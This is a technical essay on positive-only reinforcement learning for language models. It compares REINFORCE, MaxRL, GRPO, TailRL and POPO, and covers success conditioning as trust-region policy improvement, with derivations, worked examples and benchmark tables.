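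SCALE can make something the model learned less likely without using failures or a verifier. The direction of the change depends on the model's own confidence. Li and colleagues use a two-answer model to show that this is safe when the correct answer is already more likely, because reducing entropy then strengthens the changes that favour it. When the wrong answer is more likely, reducing entropy has the opposite effect. A model that still gave C a probability of 0.60 after fine-tuning would become more certain of 78.

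## Policy gradients computed from successes alone

As the first section showed, REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards and no baseline trains on successes alone. Suppose the model samples $N$ answers to one prompt and $K$ of them are correct. Let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, and let $S_i = \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that raises its log-probability. The REINFORCE estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i \;=\; \frac{K}{N}\times\big(\text{average of } S_i \text{ over the successes}\big)$$

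*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) writes the estimate this way and criticises it for having high variance and ignoring wrong answers. The factor $K/N$ sets how much each prompt counts in training.

### The gradient of the log pass rate

Let $p$ be the pass rate. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and the policy-gradient formula gives $\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[r S]$. In that expectation the failures count as zero, so dividing it by the probability of success leaves the average over successes:

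$$\nabla \log p \;=\; \frac{\nabla p}{p} \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,S\,]}{p} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S \mid r = 1\,\big]$$

An SFT step on successes sampled from the current model, all weighted equally, therefore follows the gradient of the log pass rate. Plain REINFORCE follows that gradient multiplied by the pass rate $p$.

In the prime-sum example, the push on the logits, averaged over successful samples, is +0.45 for A, +0.30 for B, −0.60 for C and −0.15 for D. Multiplying these values by the pass rate of 0.25 gives the REINFORCE pushes from the first section (+0.1125, +0.075, −0.15 and −0.0375).

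The identity only holds for samples from the current policy, so a developer who keeps fitting the old successes after an update is doing the filtered SFT of the previous section. (Sampling afresh after each full fit is iterated success conditioning, which the next section analyses.)

For a single prompt, the factor $p$ changes only the size of the step. But in a batch of many prompts, REINFORCE scales each prompt's success average by that prompt's pass rate, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets a factor 25 times smaller than one with a pass rate of 0.25.

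### Dividing by the number of successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, removes this factor. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes instead of the number of samples:

$$\hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i \quad \text{if } K \ge 1, \qquad \hat g = 0 \quad \text{if } K = 0$$

To find the objective behind this estimate, expand the logarithm as a power series in the failure probability:

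$$\log p \;=\; -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail, which is one minus pass@k. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1. MaxRL with $N$ samples keeps exactly the first $N$ terms, for the following reason:

1. If at least one sample succeeds, the successes are independent draws from the success-conditioned policy, so their average $S_i$ has the expected value $\nabla \log p$.
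2. If every sample fails, the estimate is zero. The probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$.
3. The expected estimate is therefore $\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\nabla p$. By the formula for a geometric series, this equals $\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$.
4. Since $\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, each term of that sum is $\frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$.

At a pass rate of 0.25, the multipliers of $\nabla p$ are 1, 0.75, 0.5625 and so on. The full series adds up to 4, and eight samples already give 3.60. At a pass rate of 0.01, the full series adds up to 100, but eight samples give only 7.7. Extra samples therefore reduce noise under both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but under MaxRL they also change the objective, mostly for hard prompts.

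Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the same finite-sample objective some months earlier. They also describe how to avoid the truncation by sampling until a fixed number of answers have succeeded. The average over those answers estimates $\nabla \log p$ without bias, but the number of samples needed is hard to control. Collecting eight successes takes 32 samples on average at a pass rate of 0.25 and 800 at a pass rate of 0.01.

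### Which function of the pass rate each method maximises

Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms do gradient ascent on the average of some increasing function of the pass rate. The derivative of that function is the weight on each prompt's $\nabla p$. For REINFORCE the function is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The word "close" matters for realistic numbers of samples. The table gives the weights for two prompts, with the 16-sample GRPO values calculated from Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula:

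| Method | Weight formula | At p = 0.25 | At p = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, unlimited samples | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2.31 | 10.05 | 4.4 |
| Log pass rate | 1/p | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| GRPO, 16 samples | (finite sum) | 2.20 | 3.73 | 1.7 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | (1−(1−p)¹⁶)/p | 3.96 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
| MaxRL, 128 samples | (1−(1−p)¹²⁸)/p | 4.00 | 72.4 | 18 |

With 16 samples, MaxRL's weight can't exceed 16 and GRPO's can't exceed about 3.9, however rare the successes are. MaxRL still puts roughly twice as much relative emphasis on the hard prompt as GRPO. The two also differ on easy prompts. GRPO's formula is symmetric, so with unlimited samples it gives a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time the same weight as one it solves 1% of the time. The log pass rate gives the easy prompt a weight of about 1.

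The choice of function matters when an update can improve performance on only one of two prompts. Suppose it could raise the pass rate on either the easy prompt from 0.25 to 0.35 or the hard one from 0.01 to 0.03. The gain on the easy prompt adds more to the average pass rate (0.10 against 0.02) and to GRPO's function (0.22 against 0.15). But the log pass rate rises more with the gain on the hard prompt (1.10 against 0.34), so a model trained to maximize it would improve on the hard prompt.

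*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents the logarithm of the pass rate as the principled objective, because it treats the final answer as a label and the reasoning that leads to it as a hidden variable, and maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit labels. Davis and Recht point out that the logarithm isn't a natural maximum-likelihood objective when several answers are acceptable, and they see no reason to prefer any function of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. For a single prompt, every increasing function of the pass rate is highest where the pass rate is highest. The same is true for many prompts if the model is flexible enough to solve them all. They compare the choice to that between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task.

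This seems right about where training converges, but language models are rarely trained that long, and a prompt that never produces a success contributes no update. Giving rare successes more weight can therefore change which problems the model learns at all, though whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### How failures come back

The MaxRL estimate is noisy when $K$ is small, so the practical algorithm subtracts the average of $S_i$ over all $N$ samples. This average has an expected value of zero. The coefficient of each answer becomes

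$$\frac{r_i}{K} - \frac{1}{N}$$

With eight samples and two successes, each success gets a weight of 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 and each failure gets −0.125. Failures therefore contribute a negative gradient again, so the algorithm the paper tests is not strictly positive-only.

For a single prompt, the practical MaxRL update points in the same direction as GRPO's. Both start from the reward minus the group's mean reward, but MaxRL divides by the mean and GRPO by the standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a common point of comparison in these experiments, also gives this direction, although it computes each answer's baseline from the other answers in the group. In the notation of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, all three updates are multiples of the average $S_i$ over successes minus the average over failures, and they differ only in how the multiple depends on the pass rate.

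In the paper's experiments, the subtraction lowered the variance of the gradient on mazes and two sets of maths problems at every group size tested, from 4 to 128 samples. The reduction was largest for small groups and almost disappeared for large ones. This fits the pattern that failures are most useful for reducing noise when successes are few.

When all the samples fail, the subtraction would leave only the negative part, which gives each failure a weight of −1/N. The practical algorithm skips such groups. Including them would have helped on average, because moving away from failures raises the pass rate, and their expected contribution is $(1-p)^{N-1}\nabla p$. Skipping them removes the last term of the series, so $N$ samples give only the first $N-1$ terms. Even so, skipping them worked better in the paper's experiments.

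### What the MaxRL experiments found

In the cleanest test, an image classifier was trained from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a reward of 1 when a sampled class was correct. The log-likelihood objective can be computed exactly on this task, where it is the usual cross-entropy loss. The untrained network was right about 0.1% of the time, and REINFORCE with a baseline made almost no progress from there. MaxRL improved as the number of samples per image grew and came close to cross-entropy training at 1,024 samples or more.

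Two smaller experiments compared MaxRL with other reinforcement-learning methods on tasks with no such exact loss. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve 17×17 mazes from a pool of a million, using 128 sampled paths per maze for 20,000 steps. In the other, a language model with 360 million parameters trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, again with 128 samples per problem. The scores are percentages:

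| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO, k = 16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. A developer with a small training budget might therefore have preferred GRPO.

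*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces PKPO, a method designed to maximise pass@k for one chosen $k$. It weights a prompt with pass rate $p$ by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=16$, this weight is 13.8 at a pass rate of 0.01 but only 0.21 at 0.25, so the method almost stops training on a prompt once the model solves it a quarter of the time. In the paper's experiments on MATH, moving the target from $k=1$ to $k=8$ raised Gemma2-9B's pass@16 from 42.6 to 48.4 but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7. MaxRL's series includes pass@1 along with the higher terms, which may be why it avoided this trade-off. MaxRL also beat PKPO on GSM8K by 60.3 to 53.6 at pass@16, the quantity PKPO was maximising.

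PKPO's estimator also shows that the sign of a coefficient can be misleading. Before any baseline, it gives wrong answers a positive reward. With eight samples, two successes and $k=4$, a correct answer gets 0.5 and a wrong one 0.357, because a set of four containing the wrong answer would often include a success. A reward common to all answers cancels out of the gradient on average, so the difference between the two rewards moves the policy.

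The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed up to about 20 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same pass@k. MaxRL's advantage was smaller with majority voting, which needs no verifier. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% with MaxRL and 72.4% with GRPO on MATH-500, and 14.0% against 7.0% on the harder BeyondAIME.

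The paper also suggests that MaxRL can teach a model to solve problems beyond the base model's reach. With 4,096 samples per problem, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 at least once, while the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. But only 15 of the MaxRL model's 12,288 samples on those three problems were correct. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would produce about 12 correct samples. The MaxRL model may have gained new ability, or its answers may just vary more and sometimes be correct by chance.

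The more important limit here is that none of these runs trained without failures. MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO all used the same contrast between successes and failures. The experiments are good evidence that the weighting of prompts matters. In a further comparison that supports this, a variant with the weight $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ ended about 20 points below MaxRL at pass@2048 on GSM8K. None of these results shows that a model learns better when failures are left out.

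### Graded rewards

Many tasks have rewards between 0 and 1, or scores with no natural pass mark. The MaxRL paper suggests replacing the log pass rate by the log of the mean reward, but two policies can have the same mean and very different chances of an excellent answer. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, turn the graded reward into many pass/fail tests instead. For each threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the reward exceeds $\tau$. The expected reward is the area under this curve. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average of its logarithm:

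$$\text{expected reward} = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four samples have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Three samples exceed the thresholds from 0 to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. Two exceed the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, and each gets another 0.15. Only the best sample exceeds the thresholds from 0.5 to 1, and it gets another 0.5. The final weights are 0, 0.067, 0.217 and 0.717. The best sample gets 3.3 times the weight of the next one, although its reward is only twice as large.

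If every reward is 0 or 1, the same $K$ samples exceed every threshold and each gets $1/K$, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL. TailRL's gradient expands the same way as MaxRL's, with the expected best reward among $k$ samples in place of pass@k. In practice TailRL also subtracts the group's average weight from each sample's weight, so with graded rewards, whether a sample counts as a negative depends on the rest of its group. In this example the average is 0.25 and the sample with a reward of 0.5 has a coefficient of −0.033, so training slightly discourages a partly right answer.

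Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method where good answers were rare from the start. They prepared maze-solving models whose initial chance of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% to 0.01%, then trained each with 16 samples per maze. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting points, while TailRL succeeded. The methods performed similarly once the initial success rate was high enough. On a task where a vision-language model has to click the right element of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt. But TailRL needed 8 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter one, to match RLOO's accuracy with 1,024.

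In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with TailRL, GRPO and RLOO to rewrite slow C++ programs so that they ran faster. A wrong program received a reward of 0 and a correct one received its speed-up, so returning the input unchanged scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their mean reward settled just below 1. The TailRL model made more mistakes but reached a mean reward of 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts ran at 7.7 times the input's speed on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

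GRPO and RLOO thus did worse on mean reward, which they are supposed to raise. This looks like an optimisation failure, in which the model settled on a safe answer before it could learn from the rare better ones. Giving rare successes more weight prevented this, even though all three methods also trained against below-average answers.

### Positive-Only Policy Optimization

Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO) does leave out every failed sample. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that a 0/1 reward doesn't distinguish bad failures from near misses, and that a few sampled failures cover almost none of the possible ones. The negatives here are available and labelled, and POPO discards them by design. Each training step works as follows:

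1. The model samples eight answers to each prompt, and a verifier marks them.
2. POPO keeps the correct answers and gives each one a weight equal to its probability divided by the total probability of the correct answers in the group.
3. The main loss is the weighted log-loss on these answers.
4. A similarity penalty compares the model's internal representation of each correct answer with that of a second, slower copy of the model. A small added network first transforms the current model's representation, and the loss rises as the two point in more different directions.
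5. A small entropy bonus encourages the policy to stay spread out.
6. After the update, the slow copy moves a little towards the new model, keeping 99.9% of its own parameters and taking 0.1% from the new ones.

The slow copy and the similarity penalty, which replace the usual KL penalty, come from image-representation methods that learn without negative pairs. Xu and Fang prove that the gap between the model and its copy stays bounded, below 0.001 for typical settings. This limits how fast the model can change, but the copy moves too, so the proof doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

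The weights in step 2 change the objective. If a group contains one A and one B, the weights are 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. But A is also more likely to be in the group, so its probability counts twice. Over all groups with two successes, A's average share of the weight is about 0.65, compared with 0.60 in the success-only gradient. As with Dynamic Fine-Tuning in the previous section, common solutions gain at the expense of rarer ones that are equally correct. The effect could be extreme for long answers. If two correct answers of 500 tokens differ by 0.02 per token in average log-probability, the formula as written gives the more probable one about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

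### The implicit negative gradient

How can POPO suppress wrong answers that it never trains on? Xu and Fang's explanation is an "implicit negative gradient". Treat each complete answer as having its own logit. Leaving aside the small entropy term, they prove that the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of a wrong answer $y'$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{y'}} = \pi(y' \mid x)$$

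This is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the logit of every wrong answer, and it lowers the most likely ones the most. The result is correct, but the proof uses only the fact that $y'$ isn't among the sampled successes, so the same formula applies to every correct answer that the model didn't sample.

Suppose all the successes in a group are A. B is missing from about 43% of groups of eight, so this is a common situation. The table shows the push on each logit and the effect of one update with a step size of 0.1:

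| Answer | Push on logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, sampled) | +0.85 | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| B (correct, not sampled) | −0.10 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| C (wrong) | −0.60 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| D (wrong) | −0.15 | 0.150 | 0.152 |

The first section described the same drop in B's logit under plain REINFORCE. Xu and Fang conclude that the log-loss alone makes every incorrect answer less probable, but here D has become slightly more likely. C lost so much that renormalisation raised the probabilities of B and D, even though their logits fell. If later groups also contain only A, the probabilities of B, C and D all eventually go to zero.

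So normalisation does push down likely mistakes, but the size of the push depends only on how probable an answer is, not on whether it is correct. GRPO's explicit negative terms do depend on correctness, and they don't push B down, as the first section showed. Over many fresh samples, the weakness of success-only updates averages out because B will be among the successes in other groups, but POPO's weights skew that average towards A.

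In a real model, answers share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so training on one correct solution can also raise the probability of similar solutions, both right and wrong. Only experiments can therefore show whether positive-only updates suppress mistakes in practice.

### POPO compared with GRPO

Xu and Fang trained six models on about 40,000 maths problems and compared POPO with GRPO on five benchmarks. On four of the models they also tested two refinements of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO and DAPO. All the scores are pass@8, so they show whether at least one of eight answers is correct and not how often a single answer is. The averages over the five benchmarks were:

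| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.2 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.0 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | – | – | 29.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 47.8 | – | – | 50.2 |

POPO had the highest average on every model, but on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it led Dr. GRPO by only 0.01 points and scored below GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and Fang suggest that a strong distilled model explores less and makes more sensible mistakes, so its failures are more useful to GRPO.

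The headline result is on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.67% with POPO and 30.00% with GRPO, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The averages across the five benchmarks are also less reliable than they look, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and a third has 40. Still, the differences are all in POPO's favor, so POPO is unlikely to be much worse than GRPO in this setting.

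It is less clear whether leaving out the failures caused the improvement, because POPO differs from GRPO in other ways too. It gives every prompt with at least one success the same total weight, as MaxRL does before its variance correction, and it adds the slow copy, the similarity penalty and the entropy bonus. Xu and Fang also tested a version "with negative rollouts", which gave wrong answers positive weights and so trained the model to imitate them. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 13.33% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.33% for standard POPO. This shows that filtering out wrong answers matters, but not whether training the model to make them less likely would do harm.

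The other ablations on the same model are more informative. The version of POPO closest to a plain average over successes keeps the slow copy and the similarity penalty but weights all correct answers equally. Trained on successes alone, it did about as well as GRPO, scoring 16.67% on AIME 2025 and 49.11% on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, compared with GRPO's 16.25% and 50.30%. POPO scored 13.33% and 48.37% without the slow copy, and 13.33% and 50.15% without the penalty. Averaged over the two benchmarks, POPO beat GRPO only when it had the slow copy, the penalty and unequal weights, none of which adds information about which answers are right.

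## What imitating successes optimises

The previous section covered single gradient steps on fresh successes. Developers who filter answers usually go further and fit the successes as closely as they can, so their target is the success-conditioned policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, ICML 2026) identifies the optimisation problem that this policy solves.

Russo proved that success conditioning finds the best policy inside a trust region whose radius depends only on the data. A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the old one that its past behaviour is still a good guide to them. Many reinforcement-learning methods also search for the best policy inside such a region, but the developer chooses the radius.

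### Three equal quantities

Take a single decision. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the data, $Q(a)$ the probability of success after action $a$, and $V$ the average of $Q$ under $\pi_0$, which is the pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

$$\pi_+(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{V}$$

The theorem measures the distance between two policies by their chi-squared divergence. This takes the relative change in each action's probability, squares it, and averages the squares over the old policy:

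$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

The radius is a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ to its mean:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{Q(a)}{V} - 1\right)^2$$

Action-influence is large when the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success. It is zero when all actions are equally good or when the policy always takes the same action.

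Bayes' rule gives $\pi_+/\pi_0 = Q/V$, so for the success-conditioned policy the two sums are identical. The new success rate is $\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,Q(a)$, which equals the average of $Q^2$ divided by $V$. Subtracting $V$ and dividing by $V$ gives action-influence again, so with $V_+$ for the new success rate,

$$\frac{V_+ - V}{V} \;=\; \chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \mathcal{I}$$

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are therefore the same number.

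It remains to show that no other policy in the region does better. The relative improvement of any policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)\left(\frac{Q(a)}{V} - 1\right) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\;\sqrt{\mathcal{I}}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $\chi^2$ is at most $\mathcal{I}$, the right side is at most $\mathcal{I}$, which is what $\pi_+$ achieves.

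In a task with many steps, the same three-way equality holds at every state, with improvement measured one step at a time. The trust-region problem maximises a first-order estimate of the total gain, which assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did. The trust region weights each state by how often successful attempts passed through it. Russo also proved that the true chance of success from each state rises by at least the fraction $\mathcal{I}$ at that state, so exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse.

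The guarantee compares the new policy with whoever produced the data. If a developer has only a book of correct solutions, a model that imitates them perfectly will do at least as well as the book's writers did across all their attempts, including failures the book leaves out. But the developer can't calculate how much better the model will do, because that depends on the writers' pass rate.

### From almost no gain to a perfect score

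Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that pulls each arm half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5. Among its successes, 49.5% come from one arm and 50.5% from the other, so the success-conditioned policy is almost the same as the old one. Its success rate is 0.50005, only 1% of the way from 0.5 to the 0.505 achieved by always pulling the better arm.

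The prime-sum question is at the other extreme. If the whole answer counts as one action and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, $Q$ is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. With a pass rate $p$, action-influence is then $(1-p)/p$, which is 3 for $p = 0.25$. The pass rate rises by three times its own value and reaches 1 in a single round. The two levers from the section on filtering, one of which succeeds half the time and the other always, fall in between:

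| Example | Success rate before | Action-influence | Success rate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms with 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.50005 |
| Levers with 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.111 | 0.833 |
| Prime question | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |

The trust region for the prime question contains only one policy with a pass rate of 1, which gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4. Putting all the probability on A would also give a pass rate of 1, but that policy's chi-squared divergence from the old policy is 5.67, well above the radius of 3. The exact target therefore keeps both correct answers in their original proportions.

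Russo suggests using the size of the policy change as a diagnostic, because a developer can measure it before deployment. The developer runs both models over held-out successful answers and compares their full next-token distributions at each position. If the policy has hardly changed, the developer can expect hardly any improvement. Inferring improvement from a large change is less safe, because the equality holds for the exact target, and a model that has memorised a few answers may have changed a lot without improving. How the measure behaves in real training is still an open question.

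### Why text generation is a favourable case

Language models write one token at a time, but treating a whole answer as a single action doesn't change the target. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. A model that matches the success-conditioned probabilities at every token therefore produces whole answers with the same frequencies they had among the successes.

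The section on filtering compared the opening line of a solution to a lever, because a weak opening can survive a round of filtering. The comparison holds only to the extent that the model fails to learn how successful solutions continue after such an opening. A lever fails by chance, but a solution fails because of tokens the model chose later, and the successful solutions show which continuations worked. A model that learns those continuations perfectly will always finish correctly, even after a weak opening.

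If the verifier is reliable and the model's pass rate is above zero on every training prompt, the exact target therefore has a pass rate of 1 on all of them, however long the answers are. As in the four-answer example, training on failures can then help only by making up for too few samples, imperfect fitting or poor transfer to new prompts.

Russo gives a bound for imperfect fitting. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\Delta$ its excess log-loss, the amount by which its average loss on a complete successful answer exceeds that of the exact target. Then

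$$|\,\text{success rate of }\hat\pi - \text{success rate of }\pi_+\,| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{M\,\Delta}{2}}$$

The factor $M$ accounts for distribution shift. As used in the proof, it is the largest ratio between how often $\pi_+$ visits a state and how often the successful attempts did. $M$ can be larger than 1 for a robot, because its successful runs may include lucky bounces that will not happen again when it copies the same movements. For text, $M$ is exactly 1, because nothing outside the model affects which tokens come next. This does not hold for an agent whose next input depends on a website or a user.

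Even with $M = 1$, the bound is informative for long answers only if the excess loss per token is very small. On a 500-token answer, an excess loss of 0.001 per token gives $\Delta = 0.5$ and guarantees a success rate within 0.5 of the target. At 0.004 per token, $\Delta = 2$ and the bound is 1, which any success rate satisfies.

Besides the bound being loose, the difference in log-loss between a model that is right a quarter of the time and one that is always right can be too small to notice on a training curve. When the verifier is deterministic, the excess loss of the untrained policy is $-\log p$, or 1.39 at a pass rate of 0.25, which is less than 0.003 per token over 500 tokens. Imperfect fitting is therefore a plausible source of large shortfalls, even when the loss looks good.

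### Rare actions

Russo describes success conditioning as cautious, mainly because chi-squared divergence heavily penalises moving probability towards rare actions. If three actions have probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, putting all the probability on one of the common actions gives a divergence of 1.04, while putting it all on the rare one gives 49. The corresponding values are 0.71 and 3.9 for the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, which some reinforcement-learning methods use to define their trust regions.

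Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard method, measures KL in the other direction. This KL becomes infinite if the policy drops an action completely, so no finite radius would allow the policy to stop giving answer C. Chi-squared divergence allows this, since dropping an action adds only a finite amount, limited by how common the action was.

If a policy must stay within a fixed radius of the old policy, the highest probability it can give to an action that originally had probability $\delta$ shrinks like $\sqrt{\delta}$ under chi-squared divergence, but only like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. With a radius of 1, an action that the old policy took once in 10,000 tries can reach a probability of about 1% under chi-squared and 16% under KL.

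In success conditioning, though, the radius varies. If the rare action, which has probability 0.0001, is the only one that ever succeeds, action-influence is 9,999 and the action's probability goes to 1 in one round. Rare actions gain little when the common alternatives also succeed fairly often, because no action's probability can grow by a factor of more than $1/V$ in a round. If the rare action always succeeds and the others succeed half the time, its probability only doubles in the first round, to 0.0002, and it would take 14 exact rounds to pass one half.

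### High thresholds and lucky answers

Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no outcome, but many tasks have graded scores. For scores between 0 and 1, Russo describes labelling each attempt a success with probability equal to its score, which preserves the original objective. On average this is the same as weighting attempts by their scores, so the guarantees still apply.

Developers more often set a threshold and keep the attempts that score above it. The threshold is then a proxy for the real objective. At any state, the one-step gain in true reward compares with the gain from the faithful conversion as follows, where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence on passing the threshold:

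$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with the faithful conversion}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}}\;\times\;\text{correlation}$$

The correlation is between an action's advantage in true reward and its advantage in passing the threshold. A threshold can increase the gain by separating actions more sharply, but it does harm if the correlation becomes negative.

In Russo's example there are 100 arms. One of them nearly always pays close to its mean of 0.9. The other 99 have a mean of 0.5, but their payouts are mostly near 0 or near 1. These arms vary in shape, and giving all of them the middle shape makes the effect easy to calculate:

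| What counts as success | Probability of the good arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful conversion | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Score above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Score above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The good arm passes a threshold of 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for the other arms. But it passes 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, while the others pass it 6.4% of the time. The 0.99 threshold therefore favours risky choices that happened to succeed, and average reward falls below its starting value.

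A checker that always gives an answer the same score rules out this kind of luck. But luck does affect scores when a judge is noisy, an agent's tools behave unpredictably, or a wrong argument can end on the right letter of a multiple-choice question. Sampling many answers and keeping only the few that a noisy judge scores highest has the same effect as setting a very high threshold.

### Earlier critics

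Much of the earlier theory concerns return-conditioned learning. Models such as the Decision Transformer (2021) train on recorded attempts of all qualities, with each attempt's total reward as an extra input. At test time, the user specifies a high reward and the model predicts the actions that accompanied high rewards in the training data. Unlike filtering, this method also trains on failures, but the resulting policy is still the old behaviour conditioned on a particular outcome.

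*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how imitating successes fails in a gambling task. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble also pays 1 half the time, but its average payout is −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the attempts that paid 1 were gambles. A policy that imitates those attempts gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it is trained on.

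Conditioning on a payout of 1 removes the lost gambles, which contain the information the policy needs. Paster and colleagues recover that information by grouping attempts so that the groups don't depend on how chance events turned out, then conditioning on each group's average reward. On a scale where the best possible score is 1, this raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. The method only works if the failures were recorded, because a developer who has only winning attempts can't tell the gamble from the safe action.

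Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the method finds the best possible policy if the environment is deterministic, the user asks for the best achievable reward, and the data include attempts that reached it. A little randomness can break this result. In one example, a good action succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a bad one with probability $\varepsilon$, but the policy that produced the data takes the good action only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Conditioning on success makes the two actions equally likely, so the success rate is 0.5 when it could be almost 1.

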